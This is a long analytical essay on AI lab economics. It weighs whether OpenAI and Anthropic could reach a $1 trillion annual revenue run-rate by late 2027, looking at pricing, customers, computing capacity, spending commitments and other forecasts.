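Google can also afford to sell AI cheaply because it earns so much from advertising. In June it cut its entry-level AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to Sherwood News' *Welcome to the OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google price wars*. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is a smaller threat so far, but the share of Ramp's customers paying for its products rose 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3%. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices.

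Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closest to the market Baker describes. No single company controls access to them, so sellers compete mainly on the cost of running them. The DeepSeek V4-Pro prices quoted in *Portents Of Doom* total $5.22 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens, compared with $30 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $35 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since closed much of that gap, charging $12 for the same quantity on GPT-6 Sol and 60 cents on Luna.

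These models have taken a lot of usage but probably not much revenue. The blog describes a chart by Slok in which, among the twenty most used models in June, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled 1.85 times as many tokens as American ones. At a sixth of the price, that would be about a quarter of the combined spending. In Ramp's data, 3.6% of American businesses pay for open-source or Chinese models. The labs have probably lost more revenue from cutting prices to keep customers than from customers leaving.

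Anthropic has resisted falling prices better than OpenAI. Ramp's customers paid it about 90 cents per million tokens in early September, nearly twice what they paid OpenAI. Kharazian concluded that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its edge was shrinking. By late October, both labs' prices had fallen, but Anthropic's were still almost twice as high, at 83 cents to OpenAI's 45, according to an index from the data company Ornn reported by 许超.

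### Why customers might keep paying

Anthropic can charge more partly because a cheaper model can cost more to use overall. PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimated what it costs a company to complete a typical agent task to a fixed standard, including the time employees spend dealing with failures. The task cost $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most expensive models, and $5.83 with the cheapest model. On those figures, Anthropic could charge $3.27 more per task before the cheapest model became the better deal.

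This is the best reply to Baker, and it applies mainly to difficult work. A bad email summary wastes a few seconds, but a bug in a payment system can waste days. Customers may use cheap models for routine jobs and pay for the best where mistakes are serious. Semafor reported in June that some already did this and saved up to 95%. The reply is weaker against Google than against the cheapest models, since Gemini 4 Neon costs less and does about as well at coding.

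Ramp's spending data support the idea that customers will still pay more for better models. The most capable models accounted for 69.5% of its customers' spending in October, up from 67.7% in September, even though cheaper alternatives had just appeared.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in September that she wanted business customers to pay only for completed work, rather than for tokens. If OpenAI charged $2 for each customer complaint its AI resolved, and a better model needed half the tokens, OpenAI would still collect $2 and keep the saving. If it charged by the token, its revenue from that complaint would halve. But a competitor with an equally good model could offer to resolve complaints for $1, so this pricing protects a lab's revenue only if its model is already better than its competitors' models.

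Cheaper models can also raise revenue by making new uses worthwhile. Suppose a company spends $20 on a million output tokens from Opus 5.5, then spends another $20 on 40 million output tokens from GPT-6 Luna for a new job. Its spending doubles, although its average price per token falls by 95%. A lower average price hurts the labs only when customers replace expensive tokens with cheap ones.

Customer service may be the first large example outside programming. In Ramp's data, customer service teams' share of the AI spending that could be assigned to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks companies may be using the models for chatbots, which suit cheaper and faster models. At Luna's prices, 40 output tokens bring in as much revenue as one from Opus 5.5, so new uses of this kind would have to become enormous to generate hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue.

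Aschenbrenner is counting on a more lucrative use, teams of agents that work for days with little supervision. Companies don't seem to have many of these running yet. Such agents would keep working at weekends, but Stevens (2026) finds in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that business token use still drops sharply then and that the weekend share isn't rising. Ramp's data may miss some of the heaviest users, as it seems to have missed Anthropic's October growth. Still, it would be odd for agents that are supposed to bring in most of a trillion dollars within thirteen months to have no visible effect on weekend use at so many American businesses.

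## Who would pay, and whether there is enough computing capacity

About 11,900 businesses supply three quarters of Anthropic's revenue, and at October's run-rate they spend an average of about $5 million a year each. The same businesses would have to spend about $37 million a year each for Anthropic to reach the low end of the letter's base case. Programming brings in most of the labs' revenue today, by the letter's estimate, so much of the increase would have to come from work that companies have barely begun to use AI for.

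The labs probably won't have enough computing capacity at the end of 2027 to earn $1 trillion a year at today's revenue per gigawatt. They would have to earn about three times as much per gigawatt. That is possible, since Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt seems to have more than tripled in the first ten months of 2026. It would be much harder if the labs also gave most of their new capacity to their own research.

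### Anthropic's largest customers

Anthropic's S-1/A reports more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to 30 September 2026. A year earlier there were more than 950, according to Ehsan. A profile of Anthropic by the research firm Sacra reports that these customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the year's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, roughly $230 each, which is a little less than a year of Anthropic's $20-a-month subscription.

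Spending varies widely even among Anthropic's large customers. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. The five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average, though none supplied as much as 10%. Sacra's figures imply that the top five's share fell from about 29% in the first half to 21% in the third quarter, so Anthropic may be growing less dependent on them.

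In the letter's base case, Anthropic's annual revenue run-rate reaches $600 billion to $780 billion. If large customers still supplied 74% of that and the number of large customers stayed the same, each would spend $37 million to $49 million a year. If the number grew as fast as it did last year, to about 149,000, each would need to spend $3 million to $4 million, which is less than today's average. But few companies can afford to spend $3 million a year on AI, and many of the large companies most interested in AI are presumably customers already, so more of the growth would have to come from higher spending per customer.

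### How much existing customers have increased their spending

Net revenue retention measures what last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then. It counts customers who have left as zero and excludes new ones. Anthropic's figure was about 900% on 30 September, and Rijo found it in both the original S-1 and the first amendment. At that rate, a group of customers that spent $1 million a year earlier would now be spending $9 million.

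The 900% retention figure is plausible, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times that of the same quarter in 2025. If the 900% compares those two quarters, last year's customers supplied about $12.4 billion of the $17 billion, and new customers the other $4.5 billion. In June PitchBook had estimated retention at 140%, which it called conservative, with an upper bound of 170%. The real figure was more than five times that upper bound, which is a reason not to dismiss the letter's numbers just because they are large.

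Even without new customers, another year of 900% retention would take Anthropic from $81 billion in October 2026 to $729 billion in October 2027, which is well within the letter's base case.

However, retention is measured over twelve months, and these twelve months include the boom of early 2026. In the three months to October, Anthropic's total run-rate grew at a pace that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. If that pace continued, retention would fall to 240% at most, and Anthropic's run-rate would reach about $195 billion in October 2027.

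Revenue growth that comes from bigger bills can reverse quickly, because customers can cut their usage whenever they like. Usage charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". On 30 September Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue not yet recognised, about two months' worth at October's run-rate. If the top five customers halved their spending, the run-rate would fall by about $8.5 billion, most of what Anthropic gained in October.

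Some customers also have a reason to leave, because Anthropic has begun to compete with them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers. Moving spending from one lab to the other leaves their combined revenue unchanged. The forecast becomes less likely to come true when customers leave both labs, as the coding company Cursor partly did by building one of its models on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

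Anthropic may give up some revenue by turning away customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimates that such customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $2 billion.

### Spending outside programming

According to 虎嗅网, the letter puts revenue from coding at $90 billion a year. If all of it went to the labs, it would be 60% of their $149 billion. Neither lab has published a figure that would confirm this. In February, Anthropic's run-rate was $14 billion, of which its own coding product, Claude Code, accounted for more than $2.5 billion. Other companies' coding tools also run on Claude, so coding's share of Anthropic's revenue was higher than those two figures suggest.

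Programming can't supply 60% of $1 trillion, because that would be $600 billion, about what all American software, IT and data science workers earn by the letter's estimate. Even with foreign customers, employers would have to spend about as much on AI for programming alone as they pay their programmers. Most of the new revenue therefore has to come from other work.

Large firms have started to use AI more widely. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC reports that it cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But subscriptions alone bring in little. At $20 per employee per month, Deloitte would pay $113 million a year for 470,000 employees. Reaching $1 trillion a year that way would take more than four billion subscriptions, more than the number of people in the world who have jobs. To bring in that much, employees would have to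 do as programmers do and give AI long tasks that the labs bill by usage.

In Ramp's data, customer service has recently become a visible part of business AI spending. Anthropic also hopes to sell to scientists. In September it described an experiment in which about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours. But Sacra notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed significant revenue from scientific research.

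Consumers could spend more on AI than they do now, but not enough to bring the labs' revenue to $1 trillion a year. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. Even if a billion of them paid $20 a month, which is very unlikely, OpenAI would take in only $240 billion a year.

Many companies were already unhappy with their AI bills in June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Anthropic's run-rate has risen by about 70% since June, so the complaints didn't stop companies from spending more, but they may help explain why Anthropic's growth slowed so much over the summer.

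### Customers who depend on investors

Investors' money often circulates within the AI industry, but much of it never becomes lab revenue. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, which spends some of that money on their cloud services. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investment, but the spending is a cost to Anthropic. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate by the chief investment officer of the bank UBS that a similar loop with OpenAI supplies about 13% of Nvidia's 2026 revenue. That loop is a risk for Nvidia's shareholders and adds nothing to OpenAI's sales.

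Some of the labs' revenue depends on venture capital, because some of their customers are start-ups that live on it. There seems to be no public figure for how much these start-ups spend. If they supplied a tenth of the labs' revenue, they would be paying about $15 billion a year now and $100 billion a year once the labs' revenue reached $1 trillion. Anthropic, one of the best-funded start-ups ever, has raised about $125 billion in total, by Sacra's count. Investors are unlikely to put up $100 billion every year just for start-ups' AI bills, so most of that money would have to come from the start-ups' own customers.

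A few customers also own shares in the labs. Aschenbrenner's fund is one of them, but it spends far too little on Claude to affect the forecast.

Tighter credit would probably hurt the labs' supply of computing before it hurt their sales. The largest technology companies build much of the capacity that the labs rent. In September, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, warned that these companies were investing more than their operations earned and relying increasingly on debt.

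### What a gigawatt earns

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Aschenbrenner compares companies by revenue per kilowatt-hour. According to 虎嗅网, he puts Anthropic at $2.70 and OpenAI at $1.30, compared with $0.15 for Bitcoin mining. He puts capacity used only to serve paying customers at $11.

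Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gave another figure in August in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt. That equals $5.71 per kilowatt-hour. The capacity needed for $1 trillion varies almost ninefold between these figures:

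| Revenue per kilowatt-hour | Revenue per gigawatt in a year | Gigawatts needed for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.30 (OpenAI, all capacity) | $11 billion | 88 |
| $2.70 (Anthropic, all capacity) | $24 billion | 42 |
| $5.71 (Anthropic, Patel's peak figure) | $50 billion | 20 |
| $11 (capacity serving customers only) | $96 billion | 10 |

The $2.70 figure is consistent with Anthropic's spending. Third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. At that ratio, a megawatt that earned $23.7 million a year would have cost about $13.8 million, which is within Patel's usual range of $10 million to $15 million. About half of the quarter's expense went on unusually expensive short-term capacity, so Anthropic may have had somewhat fewer megawatts than this calculation implies, each earning somewhat more.

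The letter's figures also fit the capacity that the labs seem to have. At $2.70 of revenue per kilowatt-hour, a run-rate of $81 billion requires 3.4 gigawatts. OpenAI's $50 billion net requires 4.4 gigawatts at $1.30. The total of 7.8 gigawatts is close to the 7.5 gigawatts that the letter reportedly gives for capacity in service in 2026.

The $11 figure is harder to confirm. It implies a cost of about 14 cents per dollar of sales, which matches the letter's gross margin of 86%, but both numbers come from Aschenbrenner and he may have calculated one from the other. The $11 figure is also nearly twice Patel's from August. Ten gigawatts is therefore a minimum that assumes a very high price and no computing capacity used for research.

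### How much capacity the labs will have

Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and expects 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, which draws on reporting by The Information. Patel expects OpenAI to pass 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If OpenAI then grows as fast as Anthropic, the two will have about 19 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

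At the $2.70 per kilowatt-hour that Anthropic earns now, the labs would need 42 gigawatts to reach a $1 trillion run-rate. With 19 gigawatts, less than half of that, they would have to earn about $6 per kilowatt-hour. Anthropic would have to earn even more, because reaching $600 billion to $780 billion with 9.5 gigawatts would take $7.20 to $9.40 per kilowatt-hour, or 2.7 to 3.5 times what it earns now.

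Anthropic's record makes this more plausible. At the end of 2025 it had a run-rate of $9 billion and, if Parekh's figure is for the end of the year, 1.4 gigawatts. That comes to about $0.73 of revenue per kilowatt-hour, so revenue per kilowatt-hour rose about 3.7-fold in ten months. Better chips should help raise it further. *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, 许超's summary of the Patel interview, reports that chips installed this year do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Falling prices will offset some of that gain.

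The labs might also get more capacity than they have planned. Patel argues that they earn so much per megawatt that they can outbid everyone else for new capacity. They are taking about a third of all new AI capacity this year, and he expects them to take 70% to 80% in 2028, when each would have more than 50 gigawatts. That is over three times the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic expects, but most of it would arrive after the forecast's deadline.

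Capacity rented at short notice is expensive. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an article on data centre contracts, found that the computing company CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million. The short-term price is far more than the $23.7 million that Anthropic earns from its average megawatt. If customers' work brings in $11 per kilowatt-hour, as the letter has it, a megawatt rented at the short-term price covers its cost only when customers use more than about 42% of it. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million.

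Electricity is a further constraint, mainly because power plants take so long to build. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants that developers plan to build for data centres, several times what the labs would need even at $2.70. But turbines, transformers and grid connections take years to get, as 虎嗅网 points out, so plants that are still only planned are unlikely to be powering chips by December 2027.

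### Research and customers compete for the same chips

Chips used for training in December 2027 add nothing to that month's revenue, or to the run-rate, because no customer pays for training time. The model they train may earn a great deal after its release. The agents that Anthropic's researchers use also add nothing to the company's run-rate, which it calculates from what customers spend.

Only about a quarter of Anthropic's capacity seems to serve customers, since $11 per kilowatt-hour on customers' work averages out to $2.70 across all its capacity. Two other figures that 虎嗅网 relays from the letter imply a similar share. About a third of the work that Claude models do is for Anthropic itself, and this internal use took about 15% of the company's capacity in September. Customers' use would then take about 30%, leaving more than half for training and other research.

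With 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and $11 per kilowatt-hour of customers' work, Anthropic's revenue would depend on how it divides its chips:

| Share of capacity serving customers | Anthropic's run-rate |
|---|---|
| 15% | $137 billion |
| 25% | $229 billion |
| 50% | $458 billion |
| 66% | $604 billion |
| 85% | $778 billion |

If Anthropic kept using today's share of its computing capacity to serve customers, its revenue at the end of 2027 would be almost exactly what its recent growth of 7.6% a month would produce. The letter's base case would require using two thirds or more of the capacity to serve customers.

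Patel says that the labs are shifting capacity from customers to research, and 许超 reports that most new capacity will go to internal work because the labs expect better models to be worth more than today's sales. They would have even more reason to do this if, as Aschenbrenner expects, three years' progress happens in one. His technology forecast could therefore come true and cause his revenue forecast to fail, if the labs decide that their chips are too valuable to rent out.

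Aschenbrenner could answer that research makes the work models do for customers more valuable. If better models doubled revenue to $22 per kilowatt-hour, Anthropic would reach $600 billion with a third of its capacity serving customers, leaving two thirds for research. Rapid progress and $1 trillion in revenue are therefore compatible if customers will pay twice as much for each hour of a chip's time.

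### Anthropic's $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity and the infrastructure around it, EconoTimes reports from the S-1/A. The total was $895.4 billion in the amendment eight days earlier. It covers contracts that run for up to two decades:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
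| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The $70.7 billion that Anthropic has committed in the near term looks more suited to its recent growth than to the letter's base case. If it grew at 7.6% a month, the company would earn about $125 billion in the twelve months to September 2027. That is 1.8 times the commitment, close to the third quarter's ratio of 1.72. In the base case it would earn $200 billion to $230 billion, about three times the commitment.

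This is only weak evidence that Anthropic expects slower growth. Some of its contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use, so a prudent company would commit to less than it hopes to need and rent the rest later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion in late October and added that the company would need more.

Anthropic can afford the first year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. After that its revenue must grow, though far less than Aschenbrenner forecasts. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, it would not cover the computing bill, which averages $117 billion a year from late 2027. To keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to computing costs, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue, a third of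 the low end of the letter's base case.

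## How the forecast compares with past growth and other forecasts

Other forecasts imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will have a combined run-rate of roughly $300 billion to $440 billion at the end of 2027, less than half of what Aschenbrenner expects. His forecast looks less extreme compared with the labs' past growth. To meet it, they would have to grow slightly faster than they did in 2025, but from a base five times as large. Since August, they have been growing more slowly than his forecast requires.

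Forecasters have underestimated Anthropic so badly that the gap between their forecasts and the letter's is not enough reason to dismiss the letter. Early in 2026, the company's most optimistic projection for the year was about a third of what it will probably earn. By contrast, the dates Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay gave for individual companies to reach its revenue milestones were about half a year too early, although the two labs together reached the larger milestone almost on time.

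### Growth since 2024

Epoch AI's series for the two labs, which You and Bye published in August, follows each company's own way of counting revenue. The table converts it into monthly rates, adds the latest figures, and applies each rate to the $149 billion base for fourteen months:

| Period | Combined run-rate | Growth per month | End of 2027 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 9.9% | $560 billion |
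| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 13.6% | $890 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 22% | $2,500 billion |
| April to early August 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | about 16% | $1,200 billion |
| Early August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 8% to 9% | $440 billion to $500 billion |

The forecast requires growth of 14.6% a month. That is faster than the average for 2025, which You and Bye call record-breaking, but slower than the average of about 18% for January to August 2026. In this series, the labs have grown fast enough for only about seven months, and they would now have to do so for fourteen.

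Growth has also slowed twice in 2026. In August, You and Bye noticed the first slowdown but warned against taking it literally, because the dates and amounts in press reports are uncertain. The second slowdown is larger, and the October figure for Anthropic comes from a regulatory filing rather than a press report.

### Coding agents or better models in general

You and Bye offer two explanations for the revenue surge of early 2026. The first is that coding agents became good enough for serious work around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and programmers rushed to adopt them. OpenAI had a similar surge with ChatGPT. It made about $28 million in 2022, reached an annualized $1 billion in 2023 as ChatGPT and GPT-4 became popular, and then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. If coding agents follow the same course, revenue growth will slow once most programmers who want one have one.

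The other explanation is that every big improvement in the models lets them do new kinds of work, which starts a new wave of adoption before the last one has finished. Growth would then continue as long as the models kept improving.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, fits the first explanation. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026), a regularly updated page by a forecasting company, puts its run-rate at $500 million in September 2025, $8 billion in May 2026 and, based on outside estimates, about $15 billion in August. By late summer, its growth had slowed to less than 10% a month.

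There is some evidence for the second explanation too. Cape Fear Advisors found in Anthropic's S-1 that models released in the six months to September earned over 80% of third-quarter revenue. This is weak evidence that better models bring in more money, because customers usually move to the newest model anyway, and many would have kept paying for the old one. Anthropic's growth in October is stronger evidence, because its run-rate rose 14% in the weeks after it released Opus 5.5. But OpenAI released new models on the same day and hardly grew.

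The trillion-dollar forecast can come true only if the second explanation is right and the next wave comes soon. You and Bye suggest that this wave could come from agents that can take on large projects or from AI that automates office work well beyond programming. Either would have to spread through thousands of companies by December 2027.

You and Bye call the 2026 acceleration "simply astonishing" but don't predict which explanation will prove right. They write that if the two labs passed $300 billion in the year to August 2027, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stopped improving then. On the steady path to Aschenbrenner's forecast, the labs would be at about $580 billion by August 2027.

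### How other large companies have grown

Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue extremely rarely grow by over 100% a year, according to You and Bye. They quote the research firm Exponential View, which finds that growth at software companies usually spikes and then levels off within a year or two of the product catching on.

Nvidia is probably the closest precedent at the labs' present size. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $61 billion the next year and $130 billion the year after, slightly more than doubling each time. On the steady path, OpenAI and Anthropic would start 2027 at about $196 billion and grow fivefold during the year.

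Amazon and Walmart, the world's two largest companies by revenue, each took in roughly $700 billion in 2025. In the letter's base case, Anthropic would reach about that annual revenue run-rate less than five years after it launched Claude.

These precedents count against the forecast, but less than they normally would, because they would also have ruled out the growth the labs have already achieved. Someone who relied on them at the end of 2025 would have expected the two labs to take at least a year to double their $30 billion, but the labs did it in a little over three months.

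Anthropic also has an unusually short record for a company of its size. Cape Fear Advisors compared it with six American companies that later became worth more than $1 trillion. Different ways of measuring growth gave similar results for each of those companies when it went public, but they still give widely different results for Anthropic. The third quarter of 2026 was also the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the previous quarter ($5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion).

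### What other forecasters expect

Banks and companies usually forecast a whole year's revenue, not a run-rate. The last column of this table converts such forecasts by treating a year's revenue as the run-rate in the middle of that year, and extends the others at the same monthly rate:

| Forecast | As published | Run-rate at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, letter's base case | Run-rate at the end of 2027 | $600 billion to $780 billion |
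| Anthropic, investors by Aschenbrenner's tally | Run-rate at the end of 2027 | $120 billion to $200 billion |
| Anthropic, Goldman Sachs | $136 billion of revenue in 2027 | $180 billion to $200 billion |
| Anthropic, FutureSearch median | $128 billion run-rate in May 2027 | about $200 billion |
| Anthropic, Cape Fear Advisors' higher projection | $193 billion of revenue in the next year | about $310 billion |
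| OpenAI, reported projections | $100 billion to $105 billion of revenue in 2027 | $180 billion to $240 billion, counted gross |

Goldman Sachs was the lead bank on Anthropic's IPO. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (2026) cites revenue projections that the bank reportedly gave a prospective investor: $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and more than $600 billion in 2030.

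The first of these is already too low. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a total of $52 billion leaves less than $19 billion for the fourth quarter. At October's run-rate, the company would take in about $20 billion that quarter even without further growth. Goldman probably made the projection before it knew about October, or chose numbers that Anthropic could easily beat. A bank selling shares wants an impressive forecast, but not one that the company will miss a few months later.

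Goldman and Aschenbrenner disagree more about the timing of Anthropic's growth than about its eventual size. On Goldman's figures, Anthropic would reach a run-rate of $600 billion around the middle of 2030, two and a half years later than the letter forecasts.

Anthropic's own projection is lower still. In August, *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) reported that the company expects $200 billion in revenue in 2028. That projection is probably cautious, because Anthropic would need to grow by only about 4.6% a month from October 2026 to reach it, roughly its growth rate in August and September, its slowest months of the year.

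OpenAI's plans are harder to establish. The website Live in the Future lists OpenAI's 2027 revenue target as $100 billion but gives little detail, and EconoTimes reported $105 billion. Both figures predate the news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

Leaving out the letter and Cape Fear's projection, the lower ends of the two companies' ranges add up to $300 billion and the upper ends to $440 billion. If the labs kept growing at the rates these totals imply, they would pass $1 trillion between late 2028 and the end of 2029.

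Goldman's $136 billion is also well below the $193 billion that Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the slowest growth rate they measured in Anthropic's filing. The conventional forecasts therefore imply a sharper slowdown than most of Anthropic's history would suggest. Revenue could exceed them and still fall far short of Aschenbrenner's forecast.

### What forecasting platforms and markets imply

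Of these forecasts, only FutureSearch's gives explicit probabilities. Its 80% range for Anthropic's run-rate in May 2027 is $92 billion to $188 billion. Steady growth toward the letter's base case would put Anthropic at $210 billion to $250 billion that month, so FutureSearch's range implies a less than 10% chance that the company will be on that path. Anthropic could still reach the base case by the end of the year if it grew about 18% a month from $188 billion, or about 25% a month from FutureSearch's median of $128 billion.

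These probabilities deserve only moderate trust. FutureSearch has forecast the same quantity for the same month since the spring, and its median rose from $93 billion in June to $140 billion on 20 August, fell to $112 billion on 16 October, and rose again to $128 billion on 14 November. The page also still has no figure for Anthropic's October run-rate, so the latest estimate may not account for the $81 billion.

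Anthropic's market value also gives a rough indication of the revenue investors expect. It was $1.28 trillion after the first day of trading. In late October, according to Cape Fear Advisors, investors valued Alphabet at 8.4 times its revenue and Meta at 6.7 times. At those multiples, $1.28 trillion corresponds to revenue of about $150 billion to $190 billion, which is in the middle of the range that Aschenbrenner attributes to investors. If investors expected $600 billion, Anthropic would be worth about $4 trillion at Meta's multiple.

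The shares were priced for much slower growth. Investors might also have believed in the revenue and doubted the profits, for the reasons Gavin Baker gave, but even then a company they thought likely to reach $600 billion in revenue within thirteen months would hardly trade at about twice that revenue.

There seems to be no prediction market on the trillion-dollar forecast itself. The closest is a market on the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, which Aschenbrenner expects to reach hundreds of dollars an hour. 凤凰网 reports that traders on the betting site Polymarket expect $2.16 an hour in December 2028, down from $3.10 in late November 2026, so they evidently don't expect the computing shortage he does. These prices are weak evidence about lab revenue, though, because the H100 will be an old chip by 2028 and the labs could prosper even if its rental price fell.

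### How earlier forecasts turned out

Anthropic has grown faster than nearly every early forecast predicted, including its own. In mid-2025, The Information reported that the two labs' optimistic projections for 2027 added up to $85 billion, and its headline called such numbers "wild" but worth taking seriously. Later that year, Muppidi's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* reported the company's most optimistic forecast for 2028. Early in 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic had raised its revenue projections to as much as $18 billion for that year and $55 billion for 2027.

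| Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025: $2 billion, or $4 billion in the optimistic case | $4.6 billion |
| Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2026: $20 billion to $26 billion | Above $30 billion by 6 April, $81 billion by 31 October |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2026: up to $18 billion | About $33 billion in the first nine months |
| Both labs' revenue in 2027: $85 billion | Combined run-rate of $131 billion by the end of October 2026 |
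| Anthropic's revenue in 2028: up to $70 billion | Run-rate of $81 billion by 31 October 2026 |

Anthropic's 2026 revenue will probably be about $55 billion, three times its most optimistic projection from the start of the year. If the top of investors' range for the end of 2027, $200 billion, is also too low by a factor of three, the actual figure will be $600 billion, the bottom of the letter's base case. Forecasters have made an error that large within the past year, over a forecast period of about the same length.

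The table is weaker evidence than it appears that forecasters will underestimate revenue this badly again. The 2026 forecasts were far too low because hardly anyone foresaw how quickly companies would pay for coding agents. Today's forecasters have seen that happen, so to be as wrong again they would have to miss a second surge that is proportionally as large and starts from a run-rate nine times as high.

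Recent projections have been too high as well as too low. FutureSearch cut its forecast by about a fifth in October because Anthropic's growth had slowed, and OpenAI ended November about 20% below its own plan.

### Aschenbrenner's own record on revenue

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner observed that OpenAI's run-rate had been doubling about every six months. If that continued, he wrote, it would reach about $10 billion in late 2024 or early 2025. He then extended the trend to estimate that a single big technology company, such as Google or Microsoft, would reach a $100 billion run-rate from AI in mid-2026. He called the calculation very naive, as he does the curve in the new letter, but argued that believing the result took surprisingly little imagination.

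Both dates were too early. The Information reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI had only just passed $10 billion, so the first milestone came roughly half a year late. No single company is known to have reached the second. Anthropic is the closest of the labs and, if it keeps growing at its recent rate of 7.6% a month, would get there in late January 2027, about seven months late. Aschenbrenner, however, expected the revenue to go to established technology giants, and Anthropic is not one of them.

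His earlier forecast looks much better if the two labs' run-rates are combined, as they are in the letter. The combined figure passed $100 billion by August 2026, within weeks of his date. That was remarkably good for an industry forecast made when OpenAI's run-rate was only a few billion dollars.

Doubling every six months means growing fourfold a year, the same trend Aschenbrenner starts from now. On that trend alone, the labs would reach $1 trillion in March 2028. A delay of six or seven months, like those in the individual companies' results, would push that to autumn 2028. Two milestones are too few to establish a pattern of delays, but they give no reason to expect an earlier date.

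Aschenbrenner has forecast technology well, but not politics. Dubach found that one of the essay's forecasts, that AI would soon master a difficult graduate-level science test, came true almost exactly on time. Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast will probably be less accurate than his technology forecasts but more accurate than his political ones, because revenue depends on both what the models can do and what thousands of companies decide to buy.

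The loss at Aschenbrenner's fund in July shows how much timing can matter. Prajan puts it at about $35 billion, one of the largest trading losses in history. 虎嗅网 reports that about a day after the fund sold most of its public holdings, those shares jumped 15% to 29%. Aschenbrenner may have been right about the companies, but the fund had borrowed too much to wait. His revenue forecast also has a fixed date, so it would be wrong even if the labs reached the $1 trillion run-rate a year late.

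### How critics have judged the letter

The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) treats the letter as a summary of how far Silicon Valley's and Wall Street's views of AI have diverged. The forecasts support this, since the letter's base case for Anthropic is three times the top of the range that Aschenbrenner attributes to investors.

Prajan also sees Aschenbrenner as representative of a group of people in San Francisco who are convinced that superintelligence is close. Many of them know each other well. Aschenbrenner shares office space with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose guests include several people who make similar predictions. Because they draw on the same conversations, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But they also see what happens inside the labs earlier than Wall Street does, and they have often been right about AI progress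 before others were.

虎嗅网 objects that most of the data come from the labs themselves, and that Aschenbrenner extends straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which assumes steady percentage growth. It expects electricity, financing and politics to limit growth. It argues that governments won't leave such powerful technology in private hands for long if it threatens the jobs of office workers, who vote and organise well. That is plausible over several years, but governments would have to move unusually fast to affect revenue by December 2027.

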